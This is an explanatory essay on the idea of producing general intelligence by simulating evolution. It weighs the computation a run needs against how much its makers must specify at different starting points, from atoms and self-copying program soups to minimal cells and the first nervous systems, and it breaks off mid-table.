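# Simulating Evolution to Produce General Intelligence: How the Starting Point Trades Computation Against the Complexity of the Initial State

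## The evolutionary route to machine intelligence and its two costs

Artificial general intelligence means a machine that can do roughly all the mental work people can do. Most attempts to build one train a neural network on data. Another proposal is to simulate evolution on a computer, starting with a population of simple creatures, or something simpler than creatures, and letting them vary, compete and reproduce until some descendant has general intelligence. Natural selection has produced general intelligence at least once, over about four billion years. Anyone who wanted to repeat the process would have to decide where in that history to start.

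A simulation of evolution could begin with molecules, with the first worm-like animals that had nerve cells, or with an ape a few million years short of humanity. With an early start, the computer does nearly all the work. Starting later reduces the computation, but programmers then have to specify what evolution had produced by that point, including the ape, how it grows from an egg, what it eats and what eats it. *Can we simulate human evolution to create a somewhat aligned AGI?*, an essay on making AI share human values, says we lack two things, infinite computing power and perfect knowledge of how humans evolved. The starting point determines how much of each a simulation would need.

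### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

The case for this route rests on an argument the roboticist Hans Moravec has made since the 1970s. In an essay on the website Edge, he pointed out that the largest nervous systems on Earth had doubled in mass about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms half a billion years ago. He thought machines were growing more complex about 10 million times as fast. He expected robot makers to pass through stages like those of vertebrate mental evolution, with sales determining which designs survived, and wrote that "when insight fails, Darwinian trial and error will suffice".

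The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity*. His first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and his second is that if evolution could do it, people can too, within centuries. He concludes that human-level AI will come unless a disaster or a decision stops it. He finds the second premise plausible because engineers have some foresight and evolution has none. He also considers the objections that perhaps evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, but thinks the argument survives them as a prima facie case. For someone planning a simulation, though, a need for luck would mean more runs, and a complex history would mean more for the programmers to specify.

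In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguished two arguments. Both start from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence and infer that the task was "non-hard" for an evolutionary process. Roughly, this means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and that evolution would find it on most planets with life. According to the argument from problem difficulty, engineers should therefore be able to do what blind search did, by whatever method they like. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that they will do it by simulating evolution, because computers will soon be fast enough to run the relevant natural selection within a human timescale.

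Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had mastered long before people did. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, notes that although flight evolved four separate times, design from aeronautical principles was still the better way to achieve it. The analogy therefore supports the argument from problem difficulty but gives little support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Only the latter requires simulating evolution, so it depends on how much computation that would take. Shulman and Bostrom could not find an estimate that would support the evolutionary argument, and fell back on the argument from problem difficulty.

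### What the computation pays for

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a number of FLOP is a quantity of work. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of such operations per second. Older papers, including Shulman and Bostrom's, write FLOPS for the rate. The Japanese K computer, the world's fastest when they wrote, ran at about 10^16 FLOP/s. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine would have performed about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a year.

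Natural selection needs variation among individuals, inheritance of that variation, and differences in how well the variants do. Programmers who write an evolutionary algorithm have to supply all three. In Hannun's account, they specify a genotype, which is the heritable description of a creature, and a mapping from it to the phenotype, the creature itself. They also specify how creatures reproduce, usually with random mutation and some mixing of parents' genes, and how to evaluate fitness.

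Fitness evaluation, which determines how well a variant does and hence whether it reproduces, typically takes most of the computation in simulated evolution. An animal's life serves as its evaluation in nature and requires no computer, whereas a simulation must compute each evaluation. Shulman and Bostrom think that evaluating candidates for general intelligence would plausibly mean simulating how each brain develops, learns and thinks, although a well-chosen test might take far fewer operations than simulating a whole lifetime.

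The following formula keeps track of the bill. It is a bookkeeping device for comparing starting points and does not come from the literature, though other people have discussed each of its terms:

total FLOP = T × (N × b + E) × R / S

- T is the number of simulated seconds, in other words how much evolutionary time the run covers.
- N is the number of animals alive at once, and b is the average FLOP/s that one brain takes.
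- E is the FLOP/s for the surroundings, which means everything in the simulation outside those brains: bodies, other organisms, the physical world.
- R is the expected number of runs before one succeeds.
- S is the savings factor, by which engineers could reach the same result with less computation than natural selection used.

When E is zero and R and S are both one, this is the formula Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used in her 2020 report on AI timelines to estimate about 10^41 FLOP for all animal brains since the first neurons. A later start shortens T, but it also changes other terms. Large animals have brains that perform more computation than worms' brains do, and their populations are smaller, so b goes up while N goes down. Before there were any animals, N is zero, so E accounts for all the computation.

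E is the most disputed term. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so anyone who simulates neurons must also simulate a world to stimulate them. Training the Go program AlphaGo, for example, meant computing the state of the board as well as the network. How much this matters depends on the ratio of E to N × b. Misha Yagudin, whom Sempere quotes, suggested a rough scale. If simulating the surroundings adds ten per cent to the computation for the brains, the addition is negligible given the imprecision of the estimate. If it takes as much computation as the brains, that is concerning; ten times as much is a mistake in the estimate, and 10^10 times as much is a disaster.

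Nobody has established the ratio. Sempere's range runs from about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s for the video game Minecraft to more than 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s for an Earth-sized planet with realistic weather, since a supercomputer of that speed would cover only the atmosphere. Cotra had left the term out, arguing that game-playing programs and the games they play take similar amounts of computation. In the forum comments on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, one defender of her estimate calculated that 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s, less than half of what it allots to brains, would give each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface about as much computing as a high-end graphics card. Divided among the 10^21 worms alive, the same amount gives each worm under 10,000 FLOP/s for its body and everything it touches. The defender did not think the worms mattered much, but a designer would have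 to know in advance whether they do.

R increases the computation required, and S reduces it. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then R is 1/p, so a one-in-a-thousand chance multiplies the computation by a thousand. We can infer little about p from the single success on Earth, because no one could have been around to observe a failure. Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to expect S to be large. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. Engineers could avoid both. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save; for all anyone knew, it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

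One weakness of the formula is that it divides the computation for brains and for environments by the same S. A participant in the same forum discussion doubted that more efficient learning algorithms would also make environments more efficient to simulate. That seems right, and if so, E could make up most of the remaining computation when S for brains is large.

### What the makers must specify

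The other cost, the complexity of the initial state, has no unit as convenient as the FLOP. It covers everything that someone must specify before the run begins: the genomes, the rules by which a genome grows into a body and a brain, the populations, the other species, and the physical surroundings. For a simulation that starts at the first large multicellular organisms, Hannun lists some of what nature already had, including finite resources to compete for, a wide variety of self-replicating organisms, a shared way of storing information (DNA), molecular machinery for reading it, mutation, and some exchange of genes. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Jennifer Lin asks for a complex environment, a space of possible brain designs for the search to explore, and a way to connect those designs to the environment, which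 in practice means bodies with sensors and limbs.

Measuring all this in bits would give a misleadingly small number. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts the human genome at about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, or 6 × 10^9 bits, so a thousand genomes of that size would fit on an ordinary hard disk. The amount of DNA in a cell also does not track complexity across species, a mismatch that biologists call the C-value paradox, and neither does the number of genes.

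Knowing what the bits should be is much harder than storing them. Biologists can read a living animal's genome, but they understand much less about how it produces, through a network of interacting proteins, a nervous system that can learn. A programmer who had the genome but not the rules of development could not use it to simulate the animal. For extinct animals, the genome is usually missing too, as are the genomes of the organisms they ate.

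Programmers could also leave out something important because nobody knew it mattered. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes. Many lineages evolved eyes with very different anatomy, but all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which were already present in the common ancestor of the animals that have eyes. Intelligence could be similar. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and some obscure mechanism in it may have made intelligent descendants possible in both lineages. Programmers who rebuilt that worm from its visible features would omit the mechanism, and they would have no way to tell why the run stalled.

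The parts also have to fit one another. A predator's speed, eyesight and patience must suit the prey it hunts. With slower prey it may eat the whole supply and starve, and with faster prey it starves sooner. A hundred species make 4,950 pairs, and although most of those pairs will not matter, the designer has to find out which ones do. A mistake may also remove the pressure that was supposed to make the descendants more intelligent, because arms races between predators and prey are among the explanations that Hannun lists for why evolution produces complex organisms at all. In a run that starts early, predator and prey evolve together, so computation replaces the designer's work of matching them.

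### The trade-off as a claim to test

All this suggests that starting later reduces the computation a run needs but increases how much its makers have to specify correctly. Hannun states almost exactly this, and looks for the starting point that minimises the complexity of the most advanced organism then alive plus the time evolution still needed to reach human intelligence. He places it at the appearance of large multicellular organisms, about 3.5 billion years after the Earth formed, after which complexity climbs steeply in his drawing.

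The rule may be sound, but the minimum is unreliable. Hannun says he drew the complexity curve from his own judgement. The two quantities also have different units, so he has to scale them before adding them, and a different scaling would move the minimum. Years are also a poor measure of computation, since a million years of apes and a million years of bacteria may take different amounts of computation to simulate.

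The rule could also fail. A late start might save little if the computation per simulated second rises as fast as the simulated time falls. An early start might also need a complex initial state, if only a few artificial chemistries work. Computation and the complexity of the initial state are also not fully independent. Hannun observes that every assumption a designer builds in narrows what the run can reach, and may exclude intelligence by accident. Such errors increase R in the formula.

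The computation required also depends on fidelity, the level of detail at which the simulation represents something (atoms, cells, neurons or whole animals), even if the starting point stays the same. Shulman and Bostrom's figures put a very simple model of one neuron at about 1,000 FLOP/s and an electrically realistic one at 1,200,000. Dividing the cell into compartments as well adds another three or four orders of magnitude, while lumping neurons together subtracts two or three from the simple figure. The coarsest and finest models therefore differ by about ten orders of magnitude in b alone. The range is wider for the surroundings. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* argues for simulating evolution at the level of molecules, because selection acts on whole organisms in their environment and gives the brain's operations no special status. At one operation per atom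 per second, its factors multiply to 10^60 FLOP over the same period as Cotra's estimate (the essay prints 10^70, which looks like a slip).

Fidelity also affects the complexity of the initial state, though not always in the same direction. Simulating every molecule requires knowing where all the molecules go, but not deciding which details of a cell matter. If the simulation instead represents whole animals with a few dozen traits, there is much less to specify, but the researcher must choose the right traits.

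As a compromise, Sempere asked for an estimate of the least detailed world in which natural selection could still be expected to produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to produce one and gave up, partly because it would have rested on speculation about what might have been enough rather than on what evolution actually took.

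## Starting before nervous systems: molecules, self-copying programs and a minimal cell

Simulating atoms and letting everything else follow from them is one way to avoid guessing which details of the world evolution needed. The designers would specify a starting mixture of substances, a source of energy and the laws that govern atoms. Genes, cells and brains would have to arise during the run. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* includes a rough estimate of the computation required.

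### The cost of simulating atoms

The essay takes 10^28 atoms for a human body, multiplies by 10^10 people, and multiplies again by 10^6 to cover other life and the environment. The time is 10^16 seconds, roughly the 600 million years since neurons evolved. At one operation per atom per second, the product is:

10^28 × 10^10 × 10^6 atoms × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 operations

The essay gives the number of atoms as 10^40, although its three factors multiply to 10^44. It also gives the total number of operations as 10^70, but 10^40 atoms would lead to 10^56 operations, and 10^44 atoms to 10^60. Even with the corrected total of 10^60, the run is not feasible, because it would take about 3 × 10^34 years at 10^23 operations a day, the essay's figure for the fastest supercomputers.

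An estimate of 10^60 operations is too low for a run that really starts from molecules. Such a run has to cover about four billion years, or 10^17 seconds, which raises the total to 10^61. The assumed number of atoms is also low. It equals the number in 10^16 human bodies, which have a mass of about 10^18 kilograms, less than a thousandth of the ocean's. The biggest gap is in the assumed rate of one operation per atom per second, which the essay acknowledges seems a significant underestimate.

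Chemists mostly simulate atoms with molecular dynamics, in which a program repeatedly computes the force on each atom from its neighbours and moves every atom a tiny distance. Each step has to be shorter than the fastest vibration in the molecules. A bond between hydrogen and a heavier atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), so programs usually advance by one or two femtoseconds at a time. One simulated second then takes about 10^15 steps, which raises the 10^60 operations to 10^75, even with a single operation per atom per step. Computing the forces from a few hundred neighbours would more realistically take thousands of operations per atom per step, for a total of 10^78 or more. Standard molecular dynamics also treats chemical bonds as permanent springs, so simulating the reactions that started life, which made and broke bonds, would require a method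 that needs more computation.

Even the largest reduction that Shulman and Bostrom mentioned, 25 orders of magnitude, would only bring 10^75 down to 10^50, still a billion times Cotra's estimate for animal brains.

Bruce Damer's EvoGrid, a prototype from around 2010, simulated small volumes of atoms on networked computers and used a search program to choose promising states from which to continue. It produced nothing close to a cell.

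### Self-copying programs

Other researchers have replaced chemistry with rules that take little computation to run. The best-known early system is Tierra. As *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts, Thomas Ray wrote a program that copied itself, put a colony of such programs in a virtual computer, and let them mutate while they competed for memory and processor time. The programs diversified, and some became parasites that relied on other programs to copy them. Because Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand, Tierra starts after the origin of life, as does its successor Avida.

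In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used no hand-written ancestor. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes (a byte is a number from 0 to 255). The programming language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal language. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the string, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or make a loop.

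In each round, or epoch, the computer joins programs in random pairs, runs each joined string as a single program for at most 8,192 steps, and cuts it in half again. The instructions and the data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself and its partner. If a program copies itself over its partner, the soup holds two copies. These can copy themselves in turn, so they become common even though no rule rewards copying.

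Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs in 40% of 1,000 runs, and in a few runs they did so almost immediately. Takeovers were about as frequent without mutation. To check whether the random starting strings already contained self-copiers, the researchers stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found takeovers in only three. When they added one hand-written self-copier to the soup, it took over within 128 epochs in 22% of runs. A single copy is easily lost because the program it is paired with may run first and destroy it.

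These runs take very little computation. If every program takes part once per epoch, 16,000 epochs take at most about 9 × 10^12 instructions. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report about 3 × 10^9 instructions per second for a related experiment on eight processor threads, so a full run at that speed would take under an hour. At a 40% success rate, one success takes 2.5 runs on average, so R in the formula is 2.5. Instructions and FLOP are not quite the same unit, but the total is so far below 10^60 that the difference does not matter.

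After self-copiers took over, evolution continued for a while. In one run traced byte by byte, zeros accumulated in the soup and disrupted the first self-copiers, until a new family replaced them. On a two-dimensional grid, with programs in a different language, Forth, several kinds of self-copier kept competing long after the takeover. In a version with one long string instead of separate programs, the self-copiers changed over time but mostly stayed similar to one another. These were all changes in how programs copy. Nothing resembling a nervous system evolved, and it is hard to see how one could have, because programs in the soup have no outside world to sense or act on.

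### How much the choice of rules matters

Someone has to choose the language for a soup, even though its initial state looks almost empty because the programs are random. In one Forth variant, where a single one-byte instruction can copy itself onto the neighbouring program, self-copiers took over within 1,000 epochs in almost every run. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no takeover after billions of executions in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. Self-copiers that they wrote by hand in SUBLEQ often took over quickly, but the shortest was 60 bytes, or 25 in a modified version of the language, which may be too long to arise by chance. The researchers have no general theory of which languages work, and even their Forth instruction sets did not carry over between the paired programs and the long string.

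In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), some of whom had worked on the earlier experiments, looked more closely at where the first self-copier comes from. The 2024 experiments could only detect a takeover, by checking how well the whole soup compressed. The newer detector tests individual programs. It runs a program next to random partners, lets the resulting copies run in turn for five generations, and checks how many bytes survive. This let the researchers compare the soup with random sampling, in which programs never interact.

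| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
| --- | --- |
| Interacting pairs in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the instructions | 94,000 |

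The value 64 helps because programs are 64 bytes long, so it makes it easier to set the two pointers exactly one program apart.

*Computational Life* attributed the self-copiers mainly to programs modifying themselves and each other. The results in the table weaken that claim. Interaction beats uniform sampling by a factor of about six, but sampling beats interaction once the proportions of the bytes are adjusted. At least with the best proportions, sampling keeps its advantage even if the computer changes only one byte in 200 at a time instead of drawing whole new programs. However, random sampling cannot spread a self-copier through the population, which is necessary for natural selection.

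In the table, two small design decisions reduced the search about 300-fold compared with uniform sampling: a coin flip between instructions and other bytes, and one extra byte value. This is a measured case in which a slightly more informed starting state replaced a lot of computation. It concerns only the first self-copier, though, and provides little evidence about the trade-off later in evolution.

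Knierim and colleagues also tested whether self-copiers have to build up from smaller copied pieces, as complex organisms built on simpler ones. They cancelled any interaction that joined pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Self-copiers still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. So the appearance of self-copiers in a soup does not show that parts accumulated gradually, as they would need to in a run towards intelligence.

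### Adding problems to the soup

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) later added a task besides copying. The experiment used 524,288 random 32-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor, and divided them among 32 separate grids, or niches, each with an assigned polynomial. A program that computed its polynomial correctly on three sampled inputs had a 100% chance of getting an interaction, minus a deduction if it was slow. A program that failed had a 30% chance. Computing the polynomial did not copy the program, which still had to contain its own instructions for copying.

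Self-copying and arithmetic both evolved from random bytes over a million epochs. The first successful self-copiers used a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes, and the number of solved problems fell as they spread. More compact self-copiers then replaced them, using a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which left the rest of the program free for arithmetic. Rewarding correct answers sped up this replacement, but it also happened without the reward because the compact programs survived mutation better.

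Programs solved the harder polynomials only when the niches were arranged so that 95% of interactions were between neighbours and the other 5% were with programs from anywhere in the population, which let solutions spread. Without this wider exchange, programs solved nothing harder than linear functions. When Cicala and colleagues devoted the entire population to one problem at a time, the results were much worse, even though each problem had 32 times as many programs working on it. Giving partial credit for nearly correct answers made no significant difference. Successful runs solved easier problems on the way to harder ones, often in an order that an experimenter would not have guessed. A population trained on problems in simple order of difficulty did worse on quadratic and cubic functions than one trained in the order seen in earlier runs.

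This is an advance on a soup that only copies, but it also makes the initial state more complex. The experimenters chose 32 related problems, the rewards for solving them, and a suitable rate of exchange. In another version, the computer did the copying, so programs could use all their bytes for arithmetic, and they solved more of the hard problems. Specifying reproduction in advance therefore helped, although evolved copying led to the same solutions by more varied routes.

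With four runs of 512 instructions per program per epoch, the whole experiment takes at most about 10^15 instructions, a hundred times the upper bound for the 2024 soup. It produced programs that evaluate polynomials modulo 256. The researchers describe a ceiling on complexity, which they attribute to the 32-byte limit on program length and the lack of any way for programs to cooperate. With a larger set of 64 niches, programs evolved that could evaluate polynomials up to the sixth degree. Longer programs and more varied problems might raise the ceiling further, but no trend yet lets us estimate how much computation it would take to get from polynomials to anything like an animal.

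### Starting from a minimal cell

A simulation could also skip the origin of life and begin with a bacterium. The simplest candidate is JCVI-syn3A, or Syn3A, which researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made by removing genes that a natural bacterium did not need in the laboratory. It has 493 genes, and its genome is roughly a tenth the size of that of *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. It divides about every 105 minutes.

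Whole-cell simulation began with a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a natural parasite with 525 genes. According to *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype*, the model split the cell into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each one independently for every simulated second. Simulating one cell division took 10 hours on a 128-core cluster, about as long as the living cell takes to divide.

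In *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a more connected model of Syn3A, with 7,765 kinds of molecules and intermediates and over 7,200 reactions. To set up the initial state of the spatial version, they took the positions of 503 ribosomes, which make proteins, from electron-microscope images. They folded the DNA around the ribosomes and placed more than 77,000 proteins at random. Each reaction also needs a rate. Reactions of the same type can share a formula, so the model needs fewer separate measurements than it has reactions, but still a large number.

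Many of those measurements came from other species. Researchers had measured most reaction rates in related organisms over several decades, and Thornburg and colleagues scaled the starting concentrations of small molecules mainly from *E. coli*. Of the 452 protein-coding genes, 87 had no clear function. Some reactions that the cell seemed to need had no known gene, so the team assumed that proteins of unknown function carried them out. They also raised the count of one sugar-splitting enzyme from a measured 227 to 775, because the measured value seemed low compared with counts in other bacteria and didn't fit well with the known chemistry. The model left out known regulatory proteins and the machinery that pinches the cell in two.

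The simulated cells still grew at close to the real rate. Their surface doubled in 97 minutes on average, against a measured doubling time of 105 minutes for the living cells. But 16% of the simulated cells ran out of a compound they needed to take up sugar, and stopped growing. Restoring one gene that the designers of Syn3A had removed solved the problem in the simulation, but this prediction had not yet been tested in the laboratory at the time.

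The model that treated the cell as a well-stirred mixture took about four hours to simulate one cell cycle. The three-dimensional version needed 8 to 10 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to simulate the first 20 minutes. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) extended the three-dimensional model to the full cycle, including growth and division. *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Yates, 2026) reports that the average simulated cycle was within two minutes of the real cycle's length. Simulating chromosome copying had slowed the program so much that the researchers ran that part on a separate GPU.

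### From one cell to a population

*QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (Center for Quantitative Cell Biology, 2026) reports that simulating 50 cells took 15,000 GPU-hours, or 300 GPU-hours per cell cycle. Evolution needs a population and many generations. At this rate, a million cells would take 3 × 10^8 GPU-hours per generation, or about four months on 100,000 GPUs. A thousand generations would take about 340 years on the same GPUs. A million living bacteria, which fit in a drop of broth, would complete a thousand generations in 73 days.

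At an assumed 10^13 FLOP/s per GPU, simulating one cell cycle takes about 10^19 FLOP, so a single bacterium needs roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* estimates 10^4 FLOP/s for a small worm's nervous system. Earth has roughly 10^30 bacteria and similar cells. Simulating that many for 10^17 seconds would take about 2 × 10^62 FLOP, which is more than the corrected estimate for atoms, mostly because the atomic estimate was so low. Syn3A contains about four billion atoms, and this model uses several hundred thousand operations per atom per second without representing any atoms individually.

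Simulating every atom would take far more computation. With femtosecond steps and one operation per atom per step, one division of Syn3A takes about 2.5 × 10^28 operations, or nearly 700 years at 10^23 operations a day. In *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023) presented molecular dynamics of all of Syn3A as a near prospect, but their approach is coarse-grained, with one particle representing several atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a later model in the same line, which has half the cell's usual diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, to make the computation more manageable.

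Mutation is another problem, and more GPUs would not solve it. The whole-cell models simulate the life of a bacterium very well, but as they stand they could not simulate its evolution, because they take their reaction rates from measurements on existing proteins. If a mutation changes one amino acid in an enzyme, the model has no way to work out the new rate. It could represent the loss of a gene, or the addition of one whose function is known. But most of the small variations that natural selection acts on would have no effect in the model unless someone supplied their consequences or added a method for predicting them.

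Syn3A is also a less simple starting point than its genome suggests. At two bits per DNA letter, its 543,000 letters would take up about 136 kilobytes. The cell can survive with so few genes because it imports amino acids, components of DNA and other nutrients from its growth medium. For its descendants to live elsewhere, someone would have to give them the ability to make these nutrients or keep supplying them. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* proposes the compressed code of a realistic simulation of a primitive cell as an upper limit on the cell's complexity, and warns that such estimates are fuzzy. By that measure, Syn3A's complexity includes its reaction rates, spatial layout and growth medium as well as its genome.

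### What abstraction does to the argument

Evolution has already produced intelligence, which gives some reason to expect that a simulation of atoms would too, since it would reproduce the process in detail. But nobody has enough computing power to run one. A soup of programs can run on an ordinary computer, but it is a different process, so the fact that chemistry led to people is weak evidence that BFF or Z80 code would lead to anything intelligent. In the formula, the abstract rules make E tiny but leave R unknown. If a particular set of rules cannot produce intelligence, R is infinite, however little computation each run takes.

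The best counterevidence is that self-copiers arose in several unrelated programming languages. This suggests that at least one major transition does not depend on the details of chemistry, and perhaps others do not either. But researchers learned this by trying languages and discarding the ones that failed, which they could do because a self-copier is easy to recognise and a run takes about an hour. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a soup full of self-copiers is progressing toward a nervous system, so a designer could spend a very long time on a run that would never succeed.

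## Starting from the first nervous systems

Most estimates of the computation needed to rerun evolution begin when animals first had nerve cells, roughly 600 million years ago. Life had existed for more than three billion years by then. A simulation that starts at this point skips the origin of life and the first cells, so its designers don't need a chemistry that can produce them. They also don't have to judge whether a population of self-copying programs is making progress.

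### Why begin with neurons

Shulman and Bostrom justify this start by considering which of evolution's achievements an engineer would have to repeat. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, although evolving those molecules may have taken a large part of all the selection that has ever occurred. If intelligence depends mainly on the structure of nervous systems, the relevant history is less than a billion years long and involves far fewer organisms. Shulman and Bostrom cite counts of 4–6 × 10^30 for the bacteria and similar cells alive today, and only 10^19 for insects. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, used the same reasoning in 2008 to argue that people could repeat evolution's progress much faster and with less computation, though he conceded that they were far from being able to match evolution's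 full resources.

Starting from the first nervous systems shortens the simulated period from four billion years to 600 million, a factor of only about seven. But simulating the world's bacteria as whole cells would take about 2 × 10^62 FLOP, while the best-known estimate for all animal brains is 10^41 FLOP. Nearly all of that difference comes from simulating only neurons and leaving out the rest of the animal, along with every organism that has no neurons.

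Eric Baum, whose objection Shulman and Bostrom report in a footnote, argued in 2004 that some developments relevant to AI came before neurons. In his view, the organisation of the genome is itself a valuable representation for an evolutionary search. The representation determines what a random mutation does. If a program stores a creature as a long list of measurements and each mutation changes one number, lengthening both front legs takes two lucky mutations. If the genome instead holds one rule for building a leg and uses it on both sides, a single mutation is enough. Animal genomes work more like this. PAX6, one of the regulatory genes shared by animals with eyes, can trigger the growth of a whole organ. When biologists switched on the mouse version in other parts of a fruit fly's body, the fly grew extra fly eyes there.

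Baum also estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, and argued that evolution therefore could not have found its solutions by brute force. This seems right, since a stretch of only 100 DNA letters has about 10^60 possible sequences, and it makes a well-organised genome more important. Nobody has estimated how much this organisation helped. But if Baum is right, a run that starts with neurons still has to account for the evolution that came before them. The designers can supply a genome that is equally well organised for search, which makes the initial state more complex, or the run can discover one, which takes more computation.

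### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom base their estimate on the number of neurons alive at one time. They begin with insects, which dominate animal life on land by weight. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Giving every insect a fruit fly's brain therefore errs on the high side:

10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

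They multiply by ten to allow for birds, reptiles, mammals and copepods (small crustaceans), which brings the total to 10^25 neurons. Humans add little to this, since fewer than 10^7 lived at any time before agriculture, each with under 10^11 neurons, so together they had fewer than 10^18.

Shulman and Bostrom then suppose that a computer runs a billion years of evolution in one year. It has to work a billion times faster than life, so the rate is:

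10^25 neurons × FLOP/s per neuron × 10^9

The simulation would require 10^37 FLOP/s with the very simple neuron model, which takes 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron, and about 10^40 with the electrically realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model. Models that also divide each neuron into compartments would require 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP/s, which matches the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range. The least demanding models, which lump neurons together, take 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, for a total of 10^34 to 10^35.

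The printed range starts at 10^31, three orders of magnitude below what the inputs yield. That figure would require simulating each neuron with only a thousandth of an operation per second. Perhaps Shulman and Bostrom twice subtracted the reduction from using the models that need the least computation. The correction gives more reason for their pessimism. They assume that computers gain one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, so a century would add about 15 orders of magnitude to the K computer's 10^16 FLOP/s. The result would almost reach the printed lower end but would be a thousand times below the corrected one.

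The one-year schedule is also unrealistic because a neuron's updates must be computed in sequence. To fit a billion years into one, the computer would have to simulate each second in a nanosecond (10^-9 seconds), during which light travels 30 centimetres and a fast processor completes about four cycles. A realistic neuron model needs at least a thousand updates per simulated second, each using the result of the one before. More machines would allow more animals but would not speed up these updates. The run would therefore probably take far longer than a year on a computer of any size, so a total in FLOP is a better measure of it than a rate.

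### Counting worms

One hypothesis in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) is that training transformative AI (TAI) would take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. TAI means software with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra compares this training to simulating natural selection from a very primitive start, such as a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. She estimates the total computation directly, from three inputs.

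- **Time.** Virtually all animals have neurons, so she dates the first ones to the split between animals and other complex-celled life, about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
- **Population.** She uses the number of nematodes, a group of mostly tiny worms. Estimates of how many are alive run from 10^20 to 10^22, and she takes 10^21.
- **Computation per animal.** She assumes 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), so this is slightly more than one operation per synapse per second.

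10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra checked the choice of a worm as the average animal against the animals with the most powerful brains. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, seven billion people perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 10^25. But for almost all of the period there were far fewer people, or none, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. The pre-agricultural population of under 10^7 people would have performed at most a thousandth as much computation as the worms.

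She calls these animals our ancestors, but most of them, like living nematodes, were distant cousins of humans. Only one lineage led to people. Including the others still makes sense because a designer could not know in advance which lineage would succeed, and because animals in different lineages ate and competed with one another.

Cotra gives reasons why 10^41 might be too low. Evolution also had to produce the precursors of neurons, and in animals with very few neurons, simulating the DNA might take more computation than simulating the nervous system. But she thinks engineers could do better than natural selection, for instance with smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness, so the estimate might also be too high. She left the central estimate unchanged, partly to let these considerations offset each other, and called this an "easy fudge". To reflect her uncertainty, she spread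 the estimate by about five orders of magnitude, leaning towards smaller amounts of computation. She says she spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other.

### Why the two estimates differ

Multiplying Shulman and Bostrom's rates by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year converts them into totals. Each *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so in the same terms Cotra's worms have 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, and 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. The table applies each neuron model to both populations.

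| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons over a billion years | Total FLOP, Cotra's worms over 10^16 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
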